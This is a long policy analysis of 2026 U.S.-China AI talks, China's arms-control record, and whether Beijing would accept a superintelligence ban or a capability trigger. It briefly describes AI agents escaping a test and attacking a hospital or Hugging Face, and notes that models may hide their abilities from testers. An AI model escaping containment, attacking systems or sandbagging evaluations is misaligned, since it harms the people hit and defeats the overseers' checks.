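The two governments had also approached the 2024 talks differently, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China treated them largely as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate talks. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk and put its National Security Council and State Department in charge. If Beijing still thinks this way, it may value the new dialogue even if it produces no limits on AI.

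Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by 19 September Beijing and Washington had signed no agreement on AI, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country.

### Xi's visit to Washington

The first session of the new dialogue took place shortly before Xi arrived, during trade negotiations in the United States. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, described the trade exchanges as candid and constructive. On 24 September a Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed that the teams had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman listed tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment among the other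 subjects, but gave no details of the AI discussion.

Putting AI under the trade mechanism has advantages because the negotiators already meet regularly and can exchange a concession on one subject for one on another. However, a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and trade officials would need a lot of technical help to judge whether a test for self-replication was sound.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development at this dialogue. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also suggests that they define urgent safety concerns and share research. Neither government has announced that its negotiators discussed the pace of development. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with Trump's public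 rejection of guardrails.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi could say this without accepting a slowdown, since the phrase has been in Chinese policy since the 2023 Initiative. Still, the two positions were nearly the opposite of the American caution and Chinese indifference that the argument over Amodei's essay might suggest.

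Both governments published results on 26 September. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), says they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The presidents had already agreed in May to establish the dialogue, so only the date and the channel were new. Xinhua's longer report on the visit, *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), gave most prominence to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". A limit that left one side permanently behind would be hard to describe that way.

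The American version also included the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's bulletin does not mention this and uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. If governments start using "super intelligence" for all AI, a ban on superintelligence would need a new name and a much more careful definition.

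The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident and say how to stop it, before Washington treated it as an act of war. But officials would probably use the channel only after something had gone wrong, as with China's domestic emergency plans. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, so it is unclear whether a worrying test result would qualify.

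Three days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, with strong interest on both sides, but had not gone into a definition.

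On the same day, Trump told the forum that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both present this as a disagreement. But Trump also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

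Trump's statements are compatible if he objects to rules written by every country but not to a bargain with China. Such a bargain would be awkward for Beijing because it has promoted the UN and WAICO, but Xi's appeal in Shenzhen suggests that Beijing will pursue a bilateral deal while continuing to promote them.

The "minimum guardrails" are much less certain than the September results. The phrase comes from press accounts of the meeting, which don't list the guardrails. Xi's reported remarks contain nothing more specific than cooperation and human control. A guardrail could equally be a threshold at which training must stop or a promise to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

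BigGo Finance also reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The two sides still met, discussed about $60 billion of tariff reductions and agreed to maintain their trade truce. So the new chip controls did not prevent Beijing from talking about AI safety. They might still prevent it from accepting a limit on training, which would be a far larger concession than holding talks.

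Amodei also changed his proposals in November, when he published principles for AI legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. China has not publicly proposed a speed limit, but it might be an easier subject for the dialogue than pacing as a whole, because TC260 has also described the danger it addresses.

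### What is agreed, reported and missing

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Agreed; first round held in September | Whether the November round took place is unconfirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed; both governments announced it | What counts as an incident, and who must report it |
| "Super intelligence" as the name for the technology | In the White House account only | Whether China agreed, and what the term covers |
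| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported after Shenzhen | What they are and whether they bind anyone |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's description of the aim in May | Whether it would restrict open-weight models |
| Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Not among the announced results | Which tests, and who would run them |
| Capability thresholds | Not among the announced results | What level would matter, and what would follow |
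| Limits on training or a duty to pause | Not among the announced results | Everything |

Shared tests would be a natural next step, though some would be much harder to arrange than others. Before the dialogue began, the Carnegie Endowment advised both sides not to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. This advice would rule out sharing much of what goes into testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. Testing whether a model can replicate itself would reveal less, so the two governments could probably compare methods and results more freely.

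Both governments would also need to be ready to act on a result. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in September that neither appeared prepared for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International. Su thought that China's central control over infrastructure and business might let it respond faster than the United States. No announced agreement requires Beijing to tell Washington or stop the training run if a Chinese laboratory detects a dangerous ability.

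## What does China's record on arms control suggest?

China has never agreed to limit the training of an AI model, so the nearest precedents come from arms control. It has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons for every member, and it has received more chemical-weapons inspections than any other country. It has refused to negotiate cuts in its nuclear arsenal as long as the American and Russian arsenals are several times larger. It supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but one too narrow to cover nearly any weapon an army might want.

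### Nuclear treaties, joined late

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. That made it one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which defines them as countries that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, Beijing denounced it as discriminatory because it lets those five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. China could have joined then without giving up a warhead, but it did not join until March 1992. Sun Xiaobo, who handles both arms control and AI at the Foreign Ministry, now calls the treaty "the cornerstone" of nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

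China's complaints about unfair rules can therefore soften, but this one took 24 years to do so, and the rules favoured China. An AI treaty could offer China similar standing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give China and the United States the first two seats on its Executive Council.

China next signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. It had carried out its last announced test on 29 July, while diplomats were still negotiating. By the usual outside counts, China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The treaty preserved a large American lead in testing experience, but China accepted it, probably because its final tests had given it the smaller warheads its newer missiles needed.

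Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot take effect until both of them and several other holdouts do. American officials have alleged since 2020 that China may have carried out very small tests, which China denies, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, and China had argued for a higher threshold.

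Beijing has been more accepting of remote monitoring. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper, the government lists six monitoring stations in China certified since 2016, which detect seismic waves, low-frequency sound and radioactive material. The government also says that it has kept to its moratorium on nuclear testing and is preparing at home to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it gives no date for ratification.

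### Why China stays out of nuclear reductions

The State Council Information Office wants the countries with the largest arsenals to first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable and legally binding. It says the other nuclear states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't specify what ratio of warheads would meet those conditions.

By outside estimates, China had about 600 warheads in 2025, the United States about 3,700 and Russia somewhat more than 4,000. If all three halved their arsenals, China would have about 300 and the United States about 1,850. The ratio would be unchanged, but China's force would be easier to destroy in a first strike. A freeze would also preserve the gap, so refusing both is rational from Beijing's position.

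The argument gets weaker as China's arsenal grows. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* (University of Padova Human Rights Centre) notes that the 2025 white paper was China's first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid expansion of its forces became public. The government still describes its forces as the minimum national security requires, but doesn't disclose their size. In *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) expected the document to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but thought it was never likely to provide it.

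Chinese officials defend this secrecy on principle, saying that each country should decide for itself how open to be and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind at present. A weaker nuclear power also has a practical reason to keep its arsenal secret, since a full inventory would help an enemy plan an attack. China does give notice of some missile launches. It has an agreement with Russia on announcing them, and in September 2024 it warned other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

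China has also proposed limits on the use of nuclear weapons. In 1994 it proposed a treaty under which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use them first against one another, and it repeated the idea in 2024. Such a promise would not require warhead counts or inspectors, and it would not reduce any country's arsenal.

The closest nuclear parallel to a cap on computing is a proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, because both would limit an ingredient. Beijing says it supports negotiating such a ban, with international verification. But it accepts talks only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block progress, and it wants all the key countries to take part. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce this material for weapons, but China has not. A production ban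 would keep China from matching the much larger stocks that Washington and Moscow built up during the Cold War. A cap on new AI chips could look similar to Beijing if American companies kept the many chips they already own.

China accepted a limit without parity when it signed the test ban in 1996, as it was far behind in both tests and warheads. It seems to have wanted enough for a deterrent rather than equal numbers, and by then it had enough test data to maintain one. Parity matters more when a treaty would cap or cut the arsenal itself, because China would then be locked into having fewer of the weapons it relies on.

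### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same obligations on all members, which must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and allow international inspectors into relevant parts of their chemical industries. China was an original party. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the State Council Information Office. No other member had received as many inspections or declared as many industrial facilities.

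These figures contradict the claim that China will never let foreign inspectors into its companies. But the convention has a special benefit for Beijing, because it requires the Japanese government to pay for destroying the large numbers of chemical weapons that Japan left in China after the Second World War. China says that the weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people and that Japan has missed four deadlines. Some of the 193 inspections outside civilian industry presumably dealt with these weapons.

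The inspections are also mostly routine visits to sites that the government itself has declared. Any member of the convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but no government has ever done so. China's record therefore shows that it tolerates scheduled visits under agreed rules, but it is unknown how it would react if foreign inspectors asked to enter a secret laboratory.

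The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspections. Beijing wants a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism", and supports a new international agency for biosecurity. Negotiators were close to agreeing a protocol in 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. American reports have also cast doubt on whether China fully gave up an earlier weapons programme, a question that a working inspection system might have helped to settle.

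China's support for verification here is welcome, but so far it has required no concessions. As long as the United States opposes a protocol, China doesn't have to decide how many visits to its own biology laboratories it would accept.

### Autonomous weapons and the five criteria

In April 2018 China told a UN expert group in Geneva that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then explained that the ban should cover only use, so countries could keep developing and producing the weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

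China developed its position in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system has at least these five characteristics:

| Characteristic | China's definition | A weapon that would escape the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to use it | An unarmed drone that finds targets for others |
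| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone that an operator can redirect in flight |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the operation once it starts | Anything with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

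The ban would apply only to a weapon with all five characteristics. A swarm that hunts soldiers without human supervision and can't be recalled would fall outside it if the swarm spared civilians and didn't learn. A weapon with all five would be nearly useless, because no commander wants a machine that might attack friendly troops and can't be stopped. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to them.

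The swarm isn't "acceptable" either, because China reserves that word for weapons that people always control and can suspend at any time. A weapon that nobody can recall but that chooses its targets carefully fits neither category, and China did not explain what rule would apply to it. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, with "tiered and categorized regulation", much the same phrase that Beijing uses for civilian AI.

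Other governments define these weapons differently. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says an autonomous weapon is commonly described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This roughly matches one of China's five criteria. In 2022, seven European countries also proposed a ban alongside regulation. Their ban would cover lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. This ban is narrow too, but unlike China's, it doesn't require a weapon to be indiscriminate and self-improving.

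The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* objects that under China's approach a highly autonomous weapon could count as lawful even if it could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. Deciding which commander was responsible for an unlawful killing would also be harder. China has a duty to review new weapons for legality, but outsiders can see very little of how it does so.

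*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes research that calls the definition an "extremely high threshold", but the Chinese delegates whom the researchers interviewed did not consider it narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight at all might soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a fair point about autonomy, but it doesn't explain why a ban should cover only weapons that also kill indiscriminately.

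China's 2022 working paper recommends the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which China has joined, as a model. The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or make them, and it has no inspections. Joining still required China to give something up, since a Chinese arms company had been marketing such a laser in 1995, the year governments adopted the protocol.

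### China's position on autonomous weapons in 2026

China has continued to speak of restraint since then. Its ambassador Li Song had already told a CCW conference in 2021 that great powers in particular should "exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In another working paper, China (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, without mentioning a ban. In October 2026, according to China Daily, Sun listed four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

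By then the United States and Russia had become the main opponents of binding rules. Xinhua, citing the Washington Post, reported that in September American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards from a draft, including human review of the military targets that AI systems select. On 29 October a UN committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China was not among the five, so it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

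At the CCW's review conference in November, China was among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority made concessions through the last night until the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

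China looks better than Russia or the United States in these accounts. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a government can support a protocol knowing that another will block it. The protocol's contents were also undecided. If negotiations had begun and China had insisted on its five criteria, the protocol might have banned almost nothing.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

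The Chinese and US leaders' statement on AI and nuclear weapons is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have accepted together, but it is a very small one. The leaders did not sign a treaty, define terms or arrange inspections. The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although MIRI summarises it as an agreement that AI should not be given control of them.

Suppose an AI system analyses radar data, reports with 95% confidence that missiles are approaching, and recommends an immediate launch. The president has six minutes and gives the order. Because a human made the decision, both countries have kept their word, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to check it.

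Qi Haotian, writing with Xiao and colleagues, makes the broader point that AI is entering military systems at many places at once, so the problem is larger than who decides to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and notes that using AI there may have benefits. He proposes that the two sides break nuclear operations into steps, identify the risk at each one and look for red lines that both could accept. He also suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to join the statement. But he expects little mutual transparency soon, because nuclear systems are sensitive, trust is low and verification is difficult.

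Beijing probably gave up nothing by promising to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The State Council Information Office describes China's nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting only on orders from the Central Military Commission, the Party and state body that controls the armed forces. Leaders who guard their authority this closely have their own reasons not to hand the decision to a machine. It is harder to predict what will happen to human control in early warning and rapid response, both of which China says it is improving, because faster systems leave people less time to think.

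### How much carries over to AI

Beijing's complaints about unfair treatment in AI closely resemble its earlier complaints about nuclear weapons. The nuclear record suggests that Beijing is sincere enough in these complaints to block an agreement that would lock in an American lead, but that it may relax once it has what it needs.

China's needs in AI are much less clear. A country with 600 warheads can deter one with 3,700 if enough of its warheads survive an attack, but nobody has identified a level of AI at which a rival's further progress would stop mattering. Customers can leave for a better model, and a more capable hacking system may defeat a slightly weaker defence. Beijing might therefore never feel safe enough to stop.

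Biological weapons offer a more hopeful comparison. Governments gave them up more easily partly because an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would escape its builders' control, being second would matter less, and a ban that applied equally to everyone would resemble bans they have accepted before. Some Chinese scientists already believe this, but the leadership has not said it does.

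Arms control already covers commercial chemicals, so AI's commercial uses are a smaller obstacle to a halt than they might seem. But the chemical convention bans making toxic chemicals for use as weapons, while letting companies make many of them for medicine or industry if they follow the rules on the most dangerous ones. Loss of control over AI doesn't depend on the developer's intentions, since a model built to design medicines could also escape. A halt would therefore have to forbid the useful product itself, and China has long insisted on the right to peaceful use in every area of arms control.

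Counting is harder as well:

| What inspectors look for in arms control | Nearest AI equivalent | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Shock waves and radioactive particles from a nuclear test | A large training run | A data centre serving customers can look much the same from outside |
| Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Ordinary businesses use them, and better methods reduce the number needed |
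| A banned chemical in a sample | A dangerous ability in a model | The result depends on how testers prompt the model and whether it hides what it can do |
| Missiles and warheads | Copies of a model | Anyone with the file can make another copy |

Chips are the most promising of these, because they are physical objects that come from few factories. China has accepted regular accounting of materials at some civilian nuclear sites under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so accounting for chips would not be entirely new. But as a recognised nuclear power, China chose which sites to offer, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the most important data centres in both China and the United States.

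Undetected cheating could also matter more under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. A nuclear treaty between China and the United States can tolerate some uncertainty, because ten hidden warheads would barely change the balance between them. But a single hidden training run might produce the system that an AI treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors would therefore need quick access to undeclared sites, including military ones, which is more than China has yet had to allow in practice for any weapon.

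## Would Beijing more readily accept a prohibition or a capability trigger?

No known official Chinese text endorses either a prohibition or a capability trigger, so the answer must be inferred from Beijing's statements on related subjects and from what China would lose under each design. A trigger looks easier for Beijing to accept, provided each developer may keep working until its own model reaches the agreed level. If the trigger stopped everyone as soon as an American model reached it, China would end up as far behind as under a ban.

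The closest thing to an official reply came on 15 September 2026, when a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the American calls for a slowdown and how China assesses AI's risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited Framework 3.0 and its updated classification of risks, and added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone. His answer was much milder than the one he gave the day before, when he warned against "fear-mongering". He shared the concern about control but neither accepted nor refused a halt.

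### The case for a trigger, and the objections

A capability trigger would fit the risk grades and emergency plans that Chinese regulators already use. Signing up would change very little for Beijing at first, because companies could keep training models and factories could keep installing them. Officials would not have to reject the Action Plan's emphasis on growth. Even Gao Wen's exception depends on capability, since it covers systems that can exceed their design or rewrite their own goals.

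Chinese scholars who write about cooperation with the United States also tend to propose parts of a trigger. Sun Chenghao, Xiao and colleagues want the two countries to promote ways of tiering, classifying and assessing risks, including loss of control, that more governments could accept. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, more specifically suggests common methods for assessing whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build and whether agents depart from human objectives during a task. Neither proposal includes a duty to stop, but a trigger would need methods like these, whereas a ban would not.

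The main objection to a capability trigger concerns who sets the threshold. Dong Ting of Tsinghua sees the definition of AI risk as a contest for power. Dong writes that some firms are good at choosing safety benchmarks that favour their own approaches, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that stress the risks they are best placed to study. American laboratories have published most of the existing danger thresholds, so a negotiator in a hurry would probably start from those.

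Liu Dian, the Fudan researcher who praised the Action Plan's tiered approach, also argued in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that more safety tests and outside audits would slow later entrants more than the leaders, who can absorb the cost. So a Chinese scholar can support graded rules at home and still oppose an American version. Another analyst told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Global Times doesn't settle policy, but its experts' argument is serious, because fixed compliance costs do fall harder on smaller companies.

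Disclosure is a separate problem. Beijing would be telling Washington that it had a new weapon if it reported that a Chinese model had passed the threshold for hacking, and admitting weakness if it reported that none had come close. The two governments could agree to exchange only a "reached" or "not reached" for each ability, using a method both knew. This would reveal much less, but each would still have to trust the other's testers.

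### The case for a prohibition, and the objections

A prohibition can be very short. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) opens by forbidding every party to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". The same terms would apply to the United States and China, as they do in the chemical and biological weapons bans that China has joined. Inspectors could count chips instead of running joint tests of a model's skill with viruses.

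A ban might also appeal to the Party, which tolerates no rival centre of power, because a system that nobody could correct or shut down might become one. Chinese officials haven't made this argument in public, though, and the Party's interest in control could instead lead them to build the most powerful AI they can under close supervision.

China may also have less to lose from such a ban than the American companies that openly aim at superintelligence. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes an American path centred on ever better models and a Chinese path that spreads AI through industry and public services. He presents general intelligence on the Chinese path as a kind of infrastructure rather than an end goal. Lu may overstate the contrast. He writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but the Five-Year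 Plan published in March 2026 calls for exploring paths towards it.

The definitions would cause trouble almost immediately. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, the draft treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. A faster training method, a better chip or a larger model for discovering drugs might count. Governments that distrust each other would each suspect the other of applying the phrase more strictly to foreign projects than to its own.

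*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* also examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that made the best-known case for a ban. It finds that the book argues far less fully for two claims that the decision depends on: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. A government that did not already fear superintelligence would want both claims proved before it gave up anything. The second claim is particularly awkward for Beijing because a ban enacted now would take effect while the United States is ahead.

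### How far behind is China?

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The figure changes with every release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index when it launched in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

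The lag also depends on the ability being measured. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months for a visual reasoning test using photos of furniture assembly. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index has been four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

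Secret tests may show larger gaps than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Testers for a capability trigger would have to keep at least some questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail. The gap measured under the rule might then be more than three months.

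All these studies compare open models with closed ones. That comparison is a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States as long as the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. None of the studies can measure unreleased models, so the true gap between laboratories could be larger or smaller.

### What three months would mean under each design

Suppose the best Chinese developer is three months behind the best American one and both progress at the same speed. Their governments sign an agreement today, when the American developer is six months away from an agreed level of ability. The agreement could take one of three forms:

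- Immediate freeze: nobody may train a more capable model from today.
- Shared halt: everybody stops when the first developer reaches the agreed level.
- Ceiling: each developer stops when its own model reaches the agreed level.

| Design | American developer stops | Chinese developer stops | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate freeze | Today | Today | Three months' progress |
| Shared halt | Month 6, at the agreed level | Month 6, three months short of it | Three months' progress |
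| Ceiling | Month 6, at the agreed level | Month 9, at the agreed level | None |

Only the ceiling lets China catch up. The shared halt is a capability trigger, but it leaves China just as far behind as the freeze does. Beijing might like it less than the freeze, because an American company's test result would determine when Chinese companies had to stop, and Chinese officials might have no way to check that result. An American company that feared being overtaken would also have a reason to claim prematurely that it had reached the trigger.

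Chip controls would widen the difference between a shared halt and a ceiling. If they held the Chinese developer to half the American speed, it would make only three months' progress in the six months before a halt, and its lag would grow from three months to six. Under a ceiling, China would still catch up, but in month 18 instead of month 9. The results also depend on the ability chosen for the trigger. In hacking, the measured lag is about seven months. A shared halt would freeze that gap, while a ceiling would let China catch up in month 13.

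A prohibition could work much like a capability trigger if it covered only models well beyond today's best. Everyone could then build up to the line, and China would have time to reach it. A line below today's best models would be an immediate freeze. Beijing would therefore have more reason to argue about where the line is and whose progress it stops than about whether the treaty calls it a ban or a trigger.

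A ceiling would also create only partial parity, because a country with many more chips could run far more copies of an equally capable model. Cai notes that American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, though that comparison leaves out Chinese government spending. Cai also observes that the capabilities of large models spread readily, while chips, computing power and data remain scarce. China would probably ask for limits on those too, or at least for access to them.

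Washington has reasons to refuse a ceiling. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", as The News International reported, and a ceiling would give up that lead. A ceiling is also less safe than a shared halt. If an ability is dangerous enough to stop an American developer, letting a Chinese developer reach it three months later creates a second dangerous system. A ceiling makes sense only where the models are still safe to keep, closer to a yellow line than a red one. It would also need to bind latecomers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less, so small developers in many countries could soon pass the ceiling.

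Beijing could also sign nothing and let American companies slow down by themselves. According to Faisal, Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its data. If every leading American company delayed by six weeks while Moonshot kept its pace, a 93-day gap would shrink to about 51 days. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed, to its competitive disadvantage. Amodei now proposes a law requiring American companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. If China did not copy the rule, a 90-day wait would nearly remove China's lag in released products, although American laboratories would still have the better models in-house.

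A country that mainly wants to catch up would do best to refuse both a prohibition and a capability trigger while its rivals restrain themselves. It would have reason to sign either one only if it feared the technology or expected its rivals to speed up again.

### MIRI's draft agreement from Beijing's side

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is mostly an immediate freeze, and it gives China a leading role. China would hold one of the first two council seats and could run its own checks on American compliance. The draft also explicitly exempts specialised uses such as self-driving cars, which would protect much of the industrial programme Lu describes.

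The agreement might ease China's access to chips. The draft's export controls are aimed mainly at countries that don't join, and it suggests offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A Chinese negotiator would presumably ask Washington to commit in writing to ending its own controls. In an online answer to critics, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect anyone who continued the prohibited work. Beijing could see this as a threat as well as an offer, since the United States and its allies already control much of that supply and use that control against China.

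MIRI's *Summary* notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines this requires. The draft relies on these bottlenecks to track new chips, but all of them are outside mainland China, so inspectors would also need to enter the factories that make chips for Huawei.

Other terms would be harder for Beijing:

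- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Many Chinese companies and universities would exceed that.
- Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. China has accepted many chemical-weapons inspections, but they were visits.
- Governments would check the ban on research by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes this feasible but also means that foreign officials would want to question China's best engineers.
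- Members could act against outsiders who tried to build superintelligence, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating if those failed. Beijing has long opposed unilateral sanctions and might have to accept pressure on a friendly country.

A two-country council also fits poorly with Chinese diplomacy. Guo repeated on 15 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and Sun writes that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2". Scher and colleagues would let other powers join the council later, which might make it fit better.

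Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would cede America's technological lead. The three-month example suggests that China would instead see it as preserving that lead, because the American models that are ahead today could keep running while no Chinese company could lawfully train one to match them. Each side could honestly describe the freeze as a concession to the other, since it would stop Americans from widening the gap and the Chinese from closing it.

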